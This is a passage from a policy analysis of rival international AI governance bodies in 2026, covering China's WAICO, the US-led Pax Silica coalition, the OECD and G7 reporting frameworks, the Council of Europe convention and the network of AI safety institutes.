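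The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which China founded and which opened in Beijing in 2016, shows how much a voting rule can matter. Members' votes depend mostly on their financial shares. China has about 26 percent of the votes, and major decisions need three-quarters, so China alone can block them. If each state in WAICO had one vote, China would have less than 3 percent. A consensus rule would protect small members, but it would also allow any government, including China's, to block a safety requirement.

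Funding can also undermine formal equality. An organisation whose host pays for the building, the staff and the projects tends to avoid offending the host, whatever its charter provides. A scale of compulsory contributions would reduce that risk, but would not appeal to members that joined in the hope of receiving help.

Safety is among WAICO's stated aims, but the tasks that Klerk lists do not include model testing, inspections or accident reporting. The 2025 Action Plan was more ambitious on safety. Chinese leaders have continued to raise the subject in speeches. In Shanghai, Xi called for greater awareness of risks and for AI to remain under human control, and he opposed putting one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Speeches can help set an organisation's priorities, but they do not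 oblige Chinese laboratories to share test results abroad.

Military AI has no place in the Chinese ministry's summary.

### Ratification and the first members' meeting

A state that signs a treaty normally intends to join it, but must then accept it under its own laws. China did so on November 6, when its legislature, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, approved the agreement in a one-sentence decision. Russia followed by government decree. Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported on November 18 that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed the decree and that the Russian foreign ministry was to notify China.

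The date on which the agreement takes effect is less certain. Klerk gives November 26, 2026, but gives the same date for Russia's decree. The date is probably right for the decree, and Klerk may have confused the two. Treaties of this kind usually take effect once a set number of states have notified the depositary, and it would be a coincidence if that happened on the day one country's decree came into force. On November 9, Guo promised to push ahead with making the organisation operational, which suggests it was still being formed.

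Its members nevertheless met in Beijing that month. The Tehran Times focused on the Iranian delegation, which proposed a specialised department on AI ethics. Emadoddin Fatemizadeh, an Iranian official responsible for science and technology, argued that AI has both civilian and military uses, and that ethics and technical progress should not hold each other back. He reported that some members had welcomed the idea. He described what Iran wanted in more practical terms, saying that China has strong technology while Iran can offer skilled people, theoretical knowledge and places to apply AI.

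Iran also asked governments to counter the military use of AI. Mohammad Reza Ghaebi, of the Iranian foreign ministry, blamed the use of AI by the United States and Israel for the deaths of 168 students at an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The two UN bodies cannot discuss military AI, but WAICO is poorly placed to do so while the countries Iran accuses are absent. China, Russia and their partners could condemn American targeting systems there without having to accept limits on their own systems.

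### The invitations to Brussels and Washington

China has invited even governments that are likely to refuse. In October 2026 it proposed that the European Commission join WAICO, according to *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* (2026), an article in the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo that relied on the Brussels publication Rapporteur and its unnamed sources. The Commission told experts from the member states about the offer the same week. The EU was already in Pax Silica, which the Commission had signed on behalf of the whole bloc.

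The EU has reasons besides its ties to Washington to hesitate over joining WAICO. In June 2025 the Commission proposed that the EU conclude the Council of Europe convention (European Commission, *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). Joining WAICO would not legally conflict with that, but the EU would be endorsing one body founded on human rights and another founded on non-interference.

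There is also a case for the EU to accept membership of WAICO. A new organisation has few settled habits, so states that join early can influence its rules more easily than latecomers can. Britain, France, Germany and Italy used this argument in 2015, when they joined the AIIB despite American objections. The bank went on to adopt environmental and social standards much like those of older lenders. The parallel is imperfect, because the Europeans were buying shares and votes in a bank. The EU would need to know what vote it would get in WAICO before it could rely on the same argument.

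The invitation to the United States came shortly before President Trump was due in Shenzhen for November's APEC summit. According to UA.News, Ambassador Xie Feng wrote in the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, that the two countries could compete and cooperate at the same time. The United States was never likely to accept, since it had voted against even the UN Panel.

China risks little by inviting the United States to join WAICO. If the United States joins, WAICO gains the standing it lacks, and if it refuses, China can point to the refusal as proof that the United States prefers exclusive blocs. The invitation may still be sincere. China could make it more convincing by offering significant concessions, such as a shared chairmanship, a secretariat whose head is not Chinese, or a right for foreign experts to test Chinese models.

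### Is it theatre?

The Business Times wrote in October that Western observers are tempted to dismiss WAICO's founding as theatre. Arindrajit Basu, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, has questioned how the organisation will function. These doubts are fair, since most signatories have done little beyond signing and travelling to meet, and the firmest steps so far are China and Russia's domestic approvals. WAICO gained nine members and held a meeting in about the time the UN Panel took to publish its first report.

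Supporters can point to Xi's promise of 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars for developing countries over the next five years, along with more cooperation with ASEAN, the African Union, BRICS and other regional groups (Inc. Russia, 2026). The training offer is a definite commitment with a deadline, unlike Guterres's proposed AI fund, but it is small. Divided evenly among the 134 countries in the main developing-country bloc at the UN, it comes to about 37 places each, or seven or eight a year. A few dozen trained officials could make a difference to a small ministry that has none, but not to a country's health service or school system. The offer also comes from China rather than WAICO, though the two were announced together, and developing countries outside the organisation may benefit from it too.

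Open-weight models are probably the more valuable contribution. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download their models' trained parameters and run the models themselves. For a government that fears losing access, a downloaded copy is better than a diplomatic assurance, because no supplier can withdraw a copy already on its servers. The government's engineers can also adapt the model to a local language without asking permission.

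But running a large model takes chips and electricity, which many of WAICO's members lack. A downloaded model also keeps much of its developer's training, including, in Chinese models, a tendency to avoid subjects that Beijing censors. Above all, Chinese companies were releasing these models before WAICO existed, and a user in Paris can download them as easily as one in Lusaka. The models are evidence that China has something useful to offer poorer countries, but they give no country a reason to join WAICO.

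Unlike the sceptics, The Business Times argued that WAICO does not need authority to shape how the world uses AI. That is plausible. If officials take Chinese courses, choose Chinese models because they are cheap and adaptable, and write national strategies from a common template, Chinese practice could become the default in dozens of countries without any binding rules, even if WAICO's summits achieve little.

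It would also leave some members with a new form of the dependence they wanted to escape. China is the initiator, host and depositary of WAICO, and its main source of technology. Members can limit the risk by buying from several suppliers and insisting on a real vote. Those that also belong to Pax Silica have some bargaining power in both, while poorer members with no other offers have much less.

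China's professed support for the UN is harder to judge. It backed the Panel and the Dialogue, and the agreement refers to the UN Charter, so WAICO does not officially oppose either body. But WAICO and the UN bodies will ask the same overstretched ministries for people and time, and WAICO will often be the one offering something in return. The UN's second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be an early test. If WAICO's members arrive with a common position already agreed in Shanghai, WAICO will have given them a stronger voice at the UN but left the UN with less to decide.

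## The case for a coalition of trusted partners

China and the UN's supporters disagree about where governments should meet to discuss AI, but both want a forum that any state can join. The Trump administration does not, and its officials argue that universal bodies are slow, tend to over-regulate and can be captured by rivals. They believe the United States and its friends are safer if they lead in AI, protect the materials and machines behind it, and share the technology with reliable partners.

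### Why the administration rejects global governance

The White House set out this policy in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*. Officials wanted other countries to adopt American AI systems, hardware and standards, and hoped to turn the American lead into an "enduring global alliance" while stopping adversaries from free-riding on it. They also planned to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. According to Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, they objected to "burdensome regulations" and to codes of conduct that promote cultural agendas at odds with American values. They proposed using the country's position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue for lighter rules, which requires the United States to take part in those bodies.

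Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, went further at the Security Council two months later. CSIS reported that he rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and called the fear that AI could threaten humanity's existence an "ideological fixation." He offered instead to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American infrastructure. According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, the United States wanted countries to keep control of their own AI policies and would work with like-minded nations.

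Kratsios made a fuller argument in New Delhi in February 2026, at the fourth of the AI summits that began at Bletchley. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that governance has to serve the needs of particular people and so "must be local". New India Abroad's *US totally rejects global AI governance* reported his complaint that forums such as the UN Dialogue maintain "a general atmosphere of fear". He said that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. The reasoning is familiar from other industries, since a large company can spread the cost of audits and paperwork over millions of customers, while a start-up in Nairobi cannot.

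The complaint about speed is well founded, as the long negotiations over the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue showed. The complaint about over-regulation applies only to what those bodies might become. Kratsios's point about poorer countries fits the priority governments gave to capacity-building before Geneva, but a lack of chips, electricity and trained people holds most of those countries back more than safety rules do.

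The fear that China will capture the UN process is reasonable, but withdrawing in response is partly self-defeating. China aligns itself with the Group of 77, whose members can outvote the West in the General Assembly. The United States can do little about that if it stays away or sends junior staff. CSIS concluded that the American rejection of the UN process adds to a leadership vacuum that China appears ready to fill.

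### From seven signatories to twenty-five

The administration organises its preferred partners mainly through Pax Silica. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, convened its first meeting in Washington on December 12, 2025. Seven states signed the founding declaration: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Helberg later said the initiative answered a need for something more agile than the G7 or G20, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026).

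The *Pax Silica Declaration* encourages partnerships across the whole AI supply chain, including mineral refining, energy, chips, data centres, the most advanced models and the software built on them. It also supports cooperation on screening investments, countering unfair dumping and enforcing one another's controls on sensitive technology. In return, the signatories will "endeavor to provide access" for trusted partners to the full range of AI technology. A partner that protects its own part of the supply chain can therefore hope for access to the rest, although nobody has a legal duty to provide that access.

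Membership grew quickly. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed in January 2026. India followed on the last day of the New Delhi summit, sooner than expected, according to Bhandari (2026), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment. At the second Pax Silica summit, on June 25 and 26, the State Department announced ten new partners:

- Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama
- the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands
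- Kazakhstan

This brought the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) reports that the count had reached 25 by August. In September, Lithuania's foreign minister said his country planned to join, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026).

The "trusted" partners need not be democracies, and Qatar and the UAE, for example, are monarchies. Helberg called the group a "coalition of capabilities", and most members supply something specific. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Gulf states have capital and energy, and Panama has the canal. *The Technopolar World Divides* (Akıllı, 2026), a paper from the Turkish think tank SETA, contrasted this with WAICO's recruitment of the states left outside: "One bloc concentrates capability; the other concentrates population and grievance."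 The paper's description of Pax Silica holds up better than its contrast with WAICO, because populous India chose Pax Silica.

An inner circle may be forming within the coalition. The ten governments behind November's San Francisco Declaration on economic security were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE. None of the ten partners from June took part. The State Department called the meeting a "Founders Retreat", so it may simply not have invited them. Still, this smaller group agreed on which technologies and infrastructure the coalition should protect. The declaration's definition of critical infrastructure covers ports, energy and communications networks, and the digital platforms that coordinate them, according to the text in Tulsa Today.

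The signatories also agreed to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, covering pro-innovation policies, AI adoption in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. "Defining these foundations together lets us protect them together," Helberg wrote afterwards, as quoted in The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

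### The AI Opportunity statement

At the June summit the United States and 34 other governments also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, a separate text that commits them to less on security and more on regulation. They support policies that advance innovation, and they promise to champion a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in all their economies. They plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and will explore exporting their AI technology together. They also want to expand access to computing power and develop trusted models, both open and closed.

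The statement has no clause on protecting sensitive technology, so a government can sign it without taking on the security side of Pax Silica, as Türkiye did. Akıllı describes Türkiye's policy as "selective engagement", dealing with both the American and Chinese groupings and joining neither.

The regulatory promise is vague enough for governments with very different laws to accept. But it is still a position on AI governance, and 35 governments adopted it within two weeks of the UN's first Dialogue. Officials who oppose strict rules in Geneva can now cite it as evidence that many other governments agree with them.

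### The fund and the Panama pilot

The administration's plan for financing Pax Silica depends on a small amount of public money attracting much more private money. On March 26, 2026, the State Department said it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" $250 million in foreign assistance to a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, infrastructure and manufacturing, according to Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. Days earlier, Helberg had described a consortium that the United States would run with investors such as Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026) reported that the consortium's members would have up to $1 trillion in assets under management.

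That figure measures what the investors own or manage, not what they have promised to Pax Silica. 3DTested's *Trump administration targets $4 trillion Pax Silica investment fund for semiconductors* later reported a target four times as large, with no explanation of how the administration would reach it. The American contribution of $250 million would be 1/16,000 of that target. Even that contribution is uncertain, because Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of it Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

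The most concrete project is the Panama pilot, which the State Department calls a "Silicon Highway". Its purpose, according to the State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), is to let officials verify where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals came from, who has handled them and whether they comply with the rules. The system would work in three stages:

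1. An AI system would collect the security filings and cargo manifests that importers and carriers already submit, look for anomalies and send risk scores to customs, tax and port authorities.
2. Inspectors would add x-ray images and detailed photographs, which AI models would compare with the declared goods. Shippers whose goods passed could join a registry of trusted parties and use a customs "Fast Lane".
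3. A cryptographically signed log would record each step from the freight facility to the destination port, so that nobody could quietly alter the history of a shipment.

The State Department presents the system as an alternative to a competitor's "insecure national transportation and logistics platform". It does not name the platform, but the description fits LOGINK, a logistics data network backed by the Chinese state. American officials worry that the operator of such a network could see, and perhaps disrupt, other countries' trade. The same concern applies to an American system, since Panama's trade data would pass through software built by an American contractor. Only American organisations could apply for the funding, and the State Department must approve every foreign participant.

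The department expected to make one to three awards from about $50 million. Applications closed on August 20, and the likely starting date was September 30. As of November 17, Bureaucracy Times could not verify a recipient or the start of any work, although it noted that an award might exist outside the records it searched. It also found that the public listing gave the programme's estimated funding as $0.

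A second phase would extend the platform to other countries. The State Department's list of priority countries includes Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, all of which have signed the WAICO agreement. American officials evidently think some of China's partners are still worth recruiting, or at least worth connecting to American systems.

### How a supply coalition shapes the rules

Members of Pax Silica deal with supply chains, access to technology and the spread of AI through their economies. Neither of its two declarations requires them to test models before release, report accidents or limit how police forces and armies use AI. The founding signatories call "trustworthy systems" essential to security but do not define the term. The proposed working group on security and resilience might take up the safety of models, but its title could equally refer to theft and sabotage.

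The United States examines advanced models at home. Tanner and colleagues describe agreements that allow a federal testing centre to evaluate models from five leading companies, and an executive order of June 2026 that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Pax Silica gives partner governments no right to see the results. This is a weakness in Kratsios's case for local governance, because a partner country can regulate how its hospitals use an American model but cannot inspect the laboratory that trained it.

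Pax Silica matters for governance. CSIS argues that the administration wants to set standards in practice by spreading American technology, and cites the July 2025 executive order on AI exports, whose stated objective is the global adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models.

Access to American technology is the main source of influence. American law lets the government control exports of advanced chips, so a buyer abroad may have to accept conditions on who can use them and where. Saeed Al Hajeri, a UAE minister of state, said that membership brings technology that many countries lack, but "in a very structured way", according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). He also expected faster American approval for Emirati investments. 3DTested reports that the State Department has tested a "concierge" service to speed up partners' purchases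 of American AI chips. A government that wants this treatment has a reason to avoid laws that American officials would call burdensome, even if nobody asks it to.

Akıllı argues that a state that builds its public administration on one power's cloud services, trains its workforce on that power's models and relies on its export licences is more durably aligned with that power than a defence treaty could make it. Each new system makes leaving harder, so the power's influence grows with use. Akıllı may underestimate how easily some users can switch, because many applications can run on more than one company's model, though chips and data centres are much harder to replace.

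Pax Silica and WAICO compete for influence over governments, although one began with supply chains and the other with a treaty. Each offers governments technology or training, and each could lead them to write national rules that suit the provider. The UN bodies have far less to offer in exchange for agreement.

### Doubts among partners and analysts

Many signatories want assurances that they will keep their access to the best American models, according to participants in a July 2026 forum that Brookings runs with the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Their concern followed the US government's hold on the release of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Cameron Kerry, a Brookings scholar and co-author of the forum's summary, had called the hold an embargo and argued that it damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

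The episode exposed a tension in the policy, because officials want foreign governments to depend on American models but also want to withhold a model when they think it is dangerous. Both aims are defensible, but a hospital or ministry that has built its services on the model will still ask whether it could lose access next time. Forum participants noted that several firms were already mixing American and Chinese models, or turning to Chinese ones where American ones were less accessible or affordable. The administration can point to the declaration's language on access and to faster chip sales, but neither guarantees that a model will stay available.

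Participants in the forum also questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public framework or roadmap, and thought its funding small for its ambitions. The San Francisco Declaration is a partial answer, since the working groups would divide up the work, but the signatories set no deadlines for them. Members of the Senate Appropriations Committee have also asked the State Department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica, Bureaucracy Times reported.

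Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written for the think tank ORF America, is sympathetic to the initiative but wants more results. The paper lists the usual criticisms, that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers it the small-group initiative best placed to keep the United States ahead in technology, a goal both American parties share. Its hub-and-spoke design, in which the United States makes a separate deal with each partner, lets the initiative draw on each partner's strengths, but it also leaves each partner negotiating alone with the much larger United States. Bean recommends that officials have investment announcements, mineral purchase agreements or money from Congress to show by the coalition's first anniversary, in December 2026.

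Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, supports the coalition's work on supply chains. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), he called the initiative "good" and "overdue" but questioned whether the United States should tie it to a choice between American and Chinese technology. He argued that many governments already fear depending too much on the United States and that Trump's policies may not last. Recent history supports the last point. The first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, while the second rejects global governance altogether.

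The State Department answered the charge of bloc-building at the launch by calling Pax Silica "a positive-sum partnership" that "is not about isolating others", according to LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica with Allies*. The declaration does not mention China, and Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, so governments do not yet have to choose between them, although American officials have reportedly warned against belonging to both. Bremmer's deeper objection is that AI should not be treated as a zero-sum contest, because managing its risks will take wider coordination. The administration has no direct reply, since it denies that managing those risks requires global institutions.

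## The case for many linked bodies

The UN's supporters, the Chinese government and the Trump administration each want other countries to work through their preferred forum. Some scholars argue that no single body needs to lead, because AI raises too many different problems for one organisation. They say specialised bodies whose work overlaps can try different rules, build expertise and carry on when one of them stalls. Such bodies already exist, including the OECD and the G7, which were working on AI years before WAICO and Pax Silica.

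### One centre or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), written before most of today's AI governance bodies existed, draws lessons from the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements. It treats centralisation as a matter of degree. For example, the World Trade Organization (WTO) governs most of world trade, while hundreds of separate treaties cover the environment.

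They found two main arguments for a central body. The first is that it can have more power. The WTO's rules carry such weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with them. Without a central authority, one treaty can undermine the aims of another. For example, from 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. The second argument is cost, because every extra body needs its own staff, experts and meetings, and poorer governments and civil society groups cannot afford to attend all the meetings.

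The first argument against a single body is that large negotiations are slow. Governments needed three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and another eight to bring it into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, but a similar negotiation among 125 countries, begun in 1986, took 91 months. A few states have much more at stake in AI, and know much more about it, than the rest, and Cihon and colleagues noted that either imbalance makes talks on new technologies especially hard.

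A central body may also be brittle. It gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails or stagnates, it can hinder better proposals. A set of separate bodies fails completely only if they all fail at once. Strict rules also tend to keep states out. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that an American president could join it without the Senate's approval, and the United States later left anyway. A reluctant power might accept a few narrow agreements even if it would refuse a comprehensive one.

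Forum shopping could help or harm. Campaigners who gave up on a slow UN forum went elsewhere to obtain a treaty banning landmines. But rich countries also moved the rules on intellectual property from one UN agency to another and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries.

Cihon and colleagues thought that a well-designed central body with a manageable remit could be the best outcome, although people who defend the present arrangement often cite their paper. They also thought that locking in a bad central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". In the meantime, they wanted researchers to monitor whether different bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to.

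The more optimistic theory comes from Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Ostrom showed that communities often manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems well without a central authority or a private owner, and in 2010 she applied this idea to the global environment. She called governance with many centres of decision "polycentric". As Cihon and colleagues summarise the argument, efforts can start to work at several levels at once, and governments can experiment and learn from one another's results.

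In the communities that Ostrom found had managed their resources successfully for generations, users watched one another and penalised those who broke the rules. Her evidence therefore supports having many centres on the condition that compliance is checked, and the AI clubs mostly lack such checks.

### Cambridge's case for convergence

Brookings scholars called consolidation premature in 2025, and the forum that Brookings runs with CEPS returned to the idea in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that one speaker there thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing bodies, like the conductor of an orchestra, instead of writing new frameworks. This role would suit the UN's small budget and lack of enforcement powers, but the other bodies would have to follow its lead, and their most powerful member rejects any UN role in AI.

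The boldest recent version of this argument comes from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports on an analysis of 1,041 policy documents that international bodies, including the UN, the OECD, NATO, ASEAN and the African Union, produced over a decade. The researchers had reason to expect fragmentation, but they found that very different organisations had settled on similar priorities, such as holding people accountable for algorithms, protecting data, helping workers adapt and cooperating on security.

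Turbov argues that this kind of agreement lasts longer than a treaty because it comes from shared problems and does not depend on diplomats staying on good terms. If one route to cooperation is blocked, others stay open, a property the article calls "distributed resilience". Governments can therefore stop asking partners to copy their rules and check only whether the partners' rules give equivalent protection.

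The article's main example is transparency. APEC economies stress that human officials should approve an AI system before it is used. ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in the local context, and the G20 relies on common principles. According to Turbov, all four let people examine, contest and correct decisions.

That is doubtful, because the four policies share an aim but protect people to different degrees. Suppose a bank's AI system rejects a loan application. Under the ASEAN approach, the applicant would learn that a machine was involved, but that alone would not let her appeal. Under the APEC approach, an official may have approved the system months earlier without her hearing of it.

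These bodies also did not converge entirely independently. Many governments belong to several of them, and the G20 drew its 2019 principles from the OECD's. Similar wording may show that officials copied a good text, which is useful but is weaker evidence that the agreement would survive a serious dispute.

### What the clubs and networks do now

The OECD provides much of the shared vocabulary. Its AI principles are not legally binding, but many national strategies refer to them. Its Global Partnership on AI had 46 member countries on six continents by February 2026, the newest being Malta and Saudi Arabia, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. The OECD has also written a common format for reporting AI incidents and is developing a policy toolkit with governments outside the partnership.

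The OECD also runs the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima Process. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, it turns the 11 actions in the G7's code of conduct into questions for companies about how they assess risks, handle incidents and share information. Companies answer voluntarily, and the OECD publishes the answers. In the first year, 25 companies answered, which Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* called modest.

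Version 2.0, launched in May 2026, has more multiple-choice questions and different questions for model developers, application developers and businesses that use AI. More than 50 companies have pledged to complete it, according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). The changes are meant to attract smaller firms and will make the framework more widely known, but they do little to reveal more about the few companies that build the most powerful models.

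G7 ministers discussed the security of frontier AI at an online meeting on October 20, 2026, and the chair's statement listed creating a high-level expert group as an option (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*).

The Council of Europe's convention is stronger on paper, but it is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. By September 2026 only the EU had ratified, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Even if four more signatories ratified by the end of December, the treaty would not take effect until April 2027. The convention had 21 signatories by October, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China.

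Portfolio cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who describes the convention as "expressive hard law". Governments that sign gain a reputation for supporting binding rules, and the text is flexible enough that they need not change much at home. Even before they ratify, though, the law of treaties requires signatories not to defeat the convention's purpose.

The Council of Europe convention would leave large gaps even if it entered into force. It excludes national defence, lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects these gaps to limit the convention's effect and adds that it exempts most private-sector activity. The convention does oblige each party to address the risks from private companies, so "exempts"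 is slightly too strong, but each party chooses how. The EU will rely on its AI Act, Norway will apply the convention's own principles to companies, and Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".

The safety institutes do the most technical work. Their network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agreed to cooperate at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and launched the network in San Francisco that November. In their first joint exercise, they tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta, on general knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented details missing from a source text. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that small differences in method could change the results. This finding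 is a good argument for the network, because governments cannot compare test results that depend on whose laboratory ran the test.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Dropping "safety" probably also made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

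In July 2026 the network issued its first guidance for independent testers (NAAIMES, 2026). It covers how to choose suitable benchmarks, how to get a model to show its full abilities, and how to record results so others can compare them. Members have also divided up some of the open questions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole products rather than the models inside them, Canada's about which findings testers should publish, and France's about what to test first when money and time are short. Defenders of many bodies have this kind of specialisation in mind.

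The summits are the most loosely organized part of the arrangement, and they have produced the most new bodies. The first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, led to the British safety institute and to an international scientific report on AI safety. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired that report, now co-chairs the UN Panel. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The Paris summit in February 2025 and the New Delhi summit in February 2026 paid more attention to investment, adoption and development, and Switzerland is due to host the next in 2027. The summits bring leaders together and give officials a deadline, but they have no permanent staff to follow up on promises.

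### Who takes part and who checks

The clubs are better linked to one another than to the world's two leading AI powers.

| Body | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Member | Not a member |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Member | Outside |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed in 2024, not ratified | Not signed |
| Network of safety institutes | Member | Not a member |
| Summit series | Signed at Bletchley, refused in Paris | Signed at Bletchley and in Paris |

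Leadership is mostly Western. Kenya is the only African member of the safety network, which has no member from Latin America and does not include India. The OECD's partnership is much broader, but it grew out of an organisation of mostly rich countries.

American membership does not guarantee American cooperation. In February, NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American testing centre, said the centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". That is normal for a government agency, but in the autumn the Trump administration went further and asked American developers not to give Britain's institute access to unreleased models. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers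 not share models* reported on October 11, citing the Telegraph, that the administration had reversed the request. LBC reported that the reversal followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister.

The episode can support either side. The network survived, and an ally with technical expertise changed Washington's mind. But the two governments are close allies in the same network, and one still cut off the other's access with a request to a few companies. No other body could have stepped in, because none had the models. Having several institutions protects against the failure of one, but not against a refusal by the government or company that controls what they all need.

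Compliance checks are weak almost everywhere. Companies describe their own conduct under the Hiroshima framework, and the OECD has no power to inspect them. Nobody is responsible for enforcing the Seoul promises. The convention has the best provisions, but it has not yet taken effect. It would require each party to report within two years of joining and to set up independent oversight at home.

Some experts think this is not enough. On October 13, 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a registry of serious security incidents. They argued that companies' voluntary commitments are insufficient, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Their proposal fits the many-bodies view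 better than it may seem to, because a body with one narrow task could work alongside the others. It would also have the kind of manageable remit that Cihon and colleagues thought a central institution needed.

Companies also complain about the number of rules. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, cite datasets of more than 1,400 AI standards and more than 200 American state and federal laws and regulations. They found that firms were unsure which to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance. Large companies can pay lawyers to work this out, so the confusion probably hurts small ones most. But international bodies are responsible for only part of it, and a single global institution would not stop California or Colorado from passing their own laws.

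### Coexistence and cooperation

Many bodies can exist side by side, and a government can belong to rival ones. Kenya tests models with American and British officials in the safety network and has also signed the WAICO agreement, and neither arrangement prevents this. But overlapping membership does not show that the groups will help each other.

The older clubs cooperate because they do different jobs for many of the same governments. The G7 wrote a code, the OECD collects reports on it, and the safety institutes work on tests, so none loses anything when another succeeds. WAICO and Pax Silica compete for influence over the same governments, so a gain for one can look like a loss to the other. Tanner and colleagues report that several participants at the Brookings-CEPS forum warned that these platforms were together deepening the impression of a world divided in two.

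Testing may be dividing in the same way. In July 2026, the same month the safety network published its guidance, a Chinese government research academy launched its own initiative at an ITU summit in Geneva, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. Comparing methods would benefit both efforts, but they could instead produce two sets of tests, each accepted by its own side. Forum participants thought the United States and China might also split over standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

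There is some precedent for separate bodies supporting wider cooperation. Some scholars think that the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, which the United States led outside the UN climate talks, helped those talks more than it harmed them, according to Cihon and colleagues. It secured promises from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. But those promises were voluntary, and the partnership included both the United States and China, while neither WAICO nor Pax Silica includes both. World trade is a stronger example, since separate agreements gradually merged into the WTO. But that took decades and had the backing of the United States, which does not want to do the same for AI.

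Britain will soon test whether an older group, the G20, can bring the rival sides together. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI, and has made this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency, LBC reported. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it avoids the membership problem of the other groups. But Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence".

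## Whether the missing body causes the rivalry

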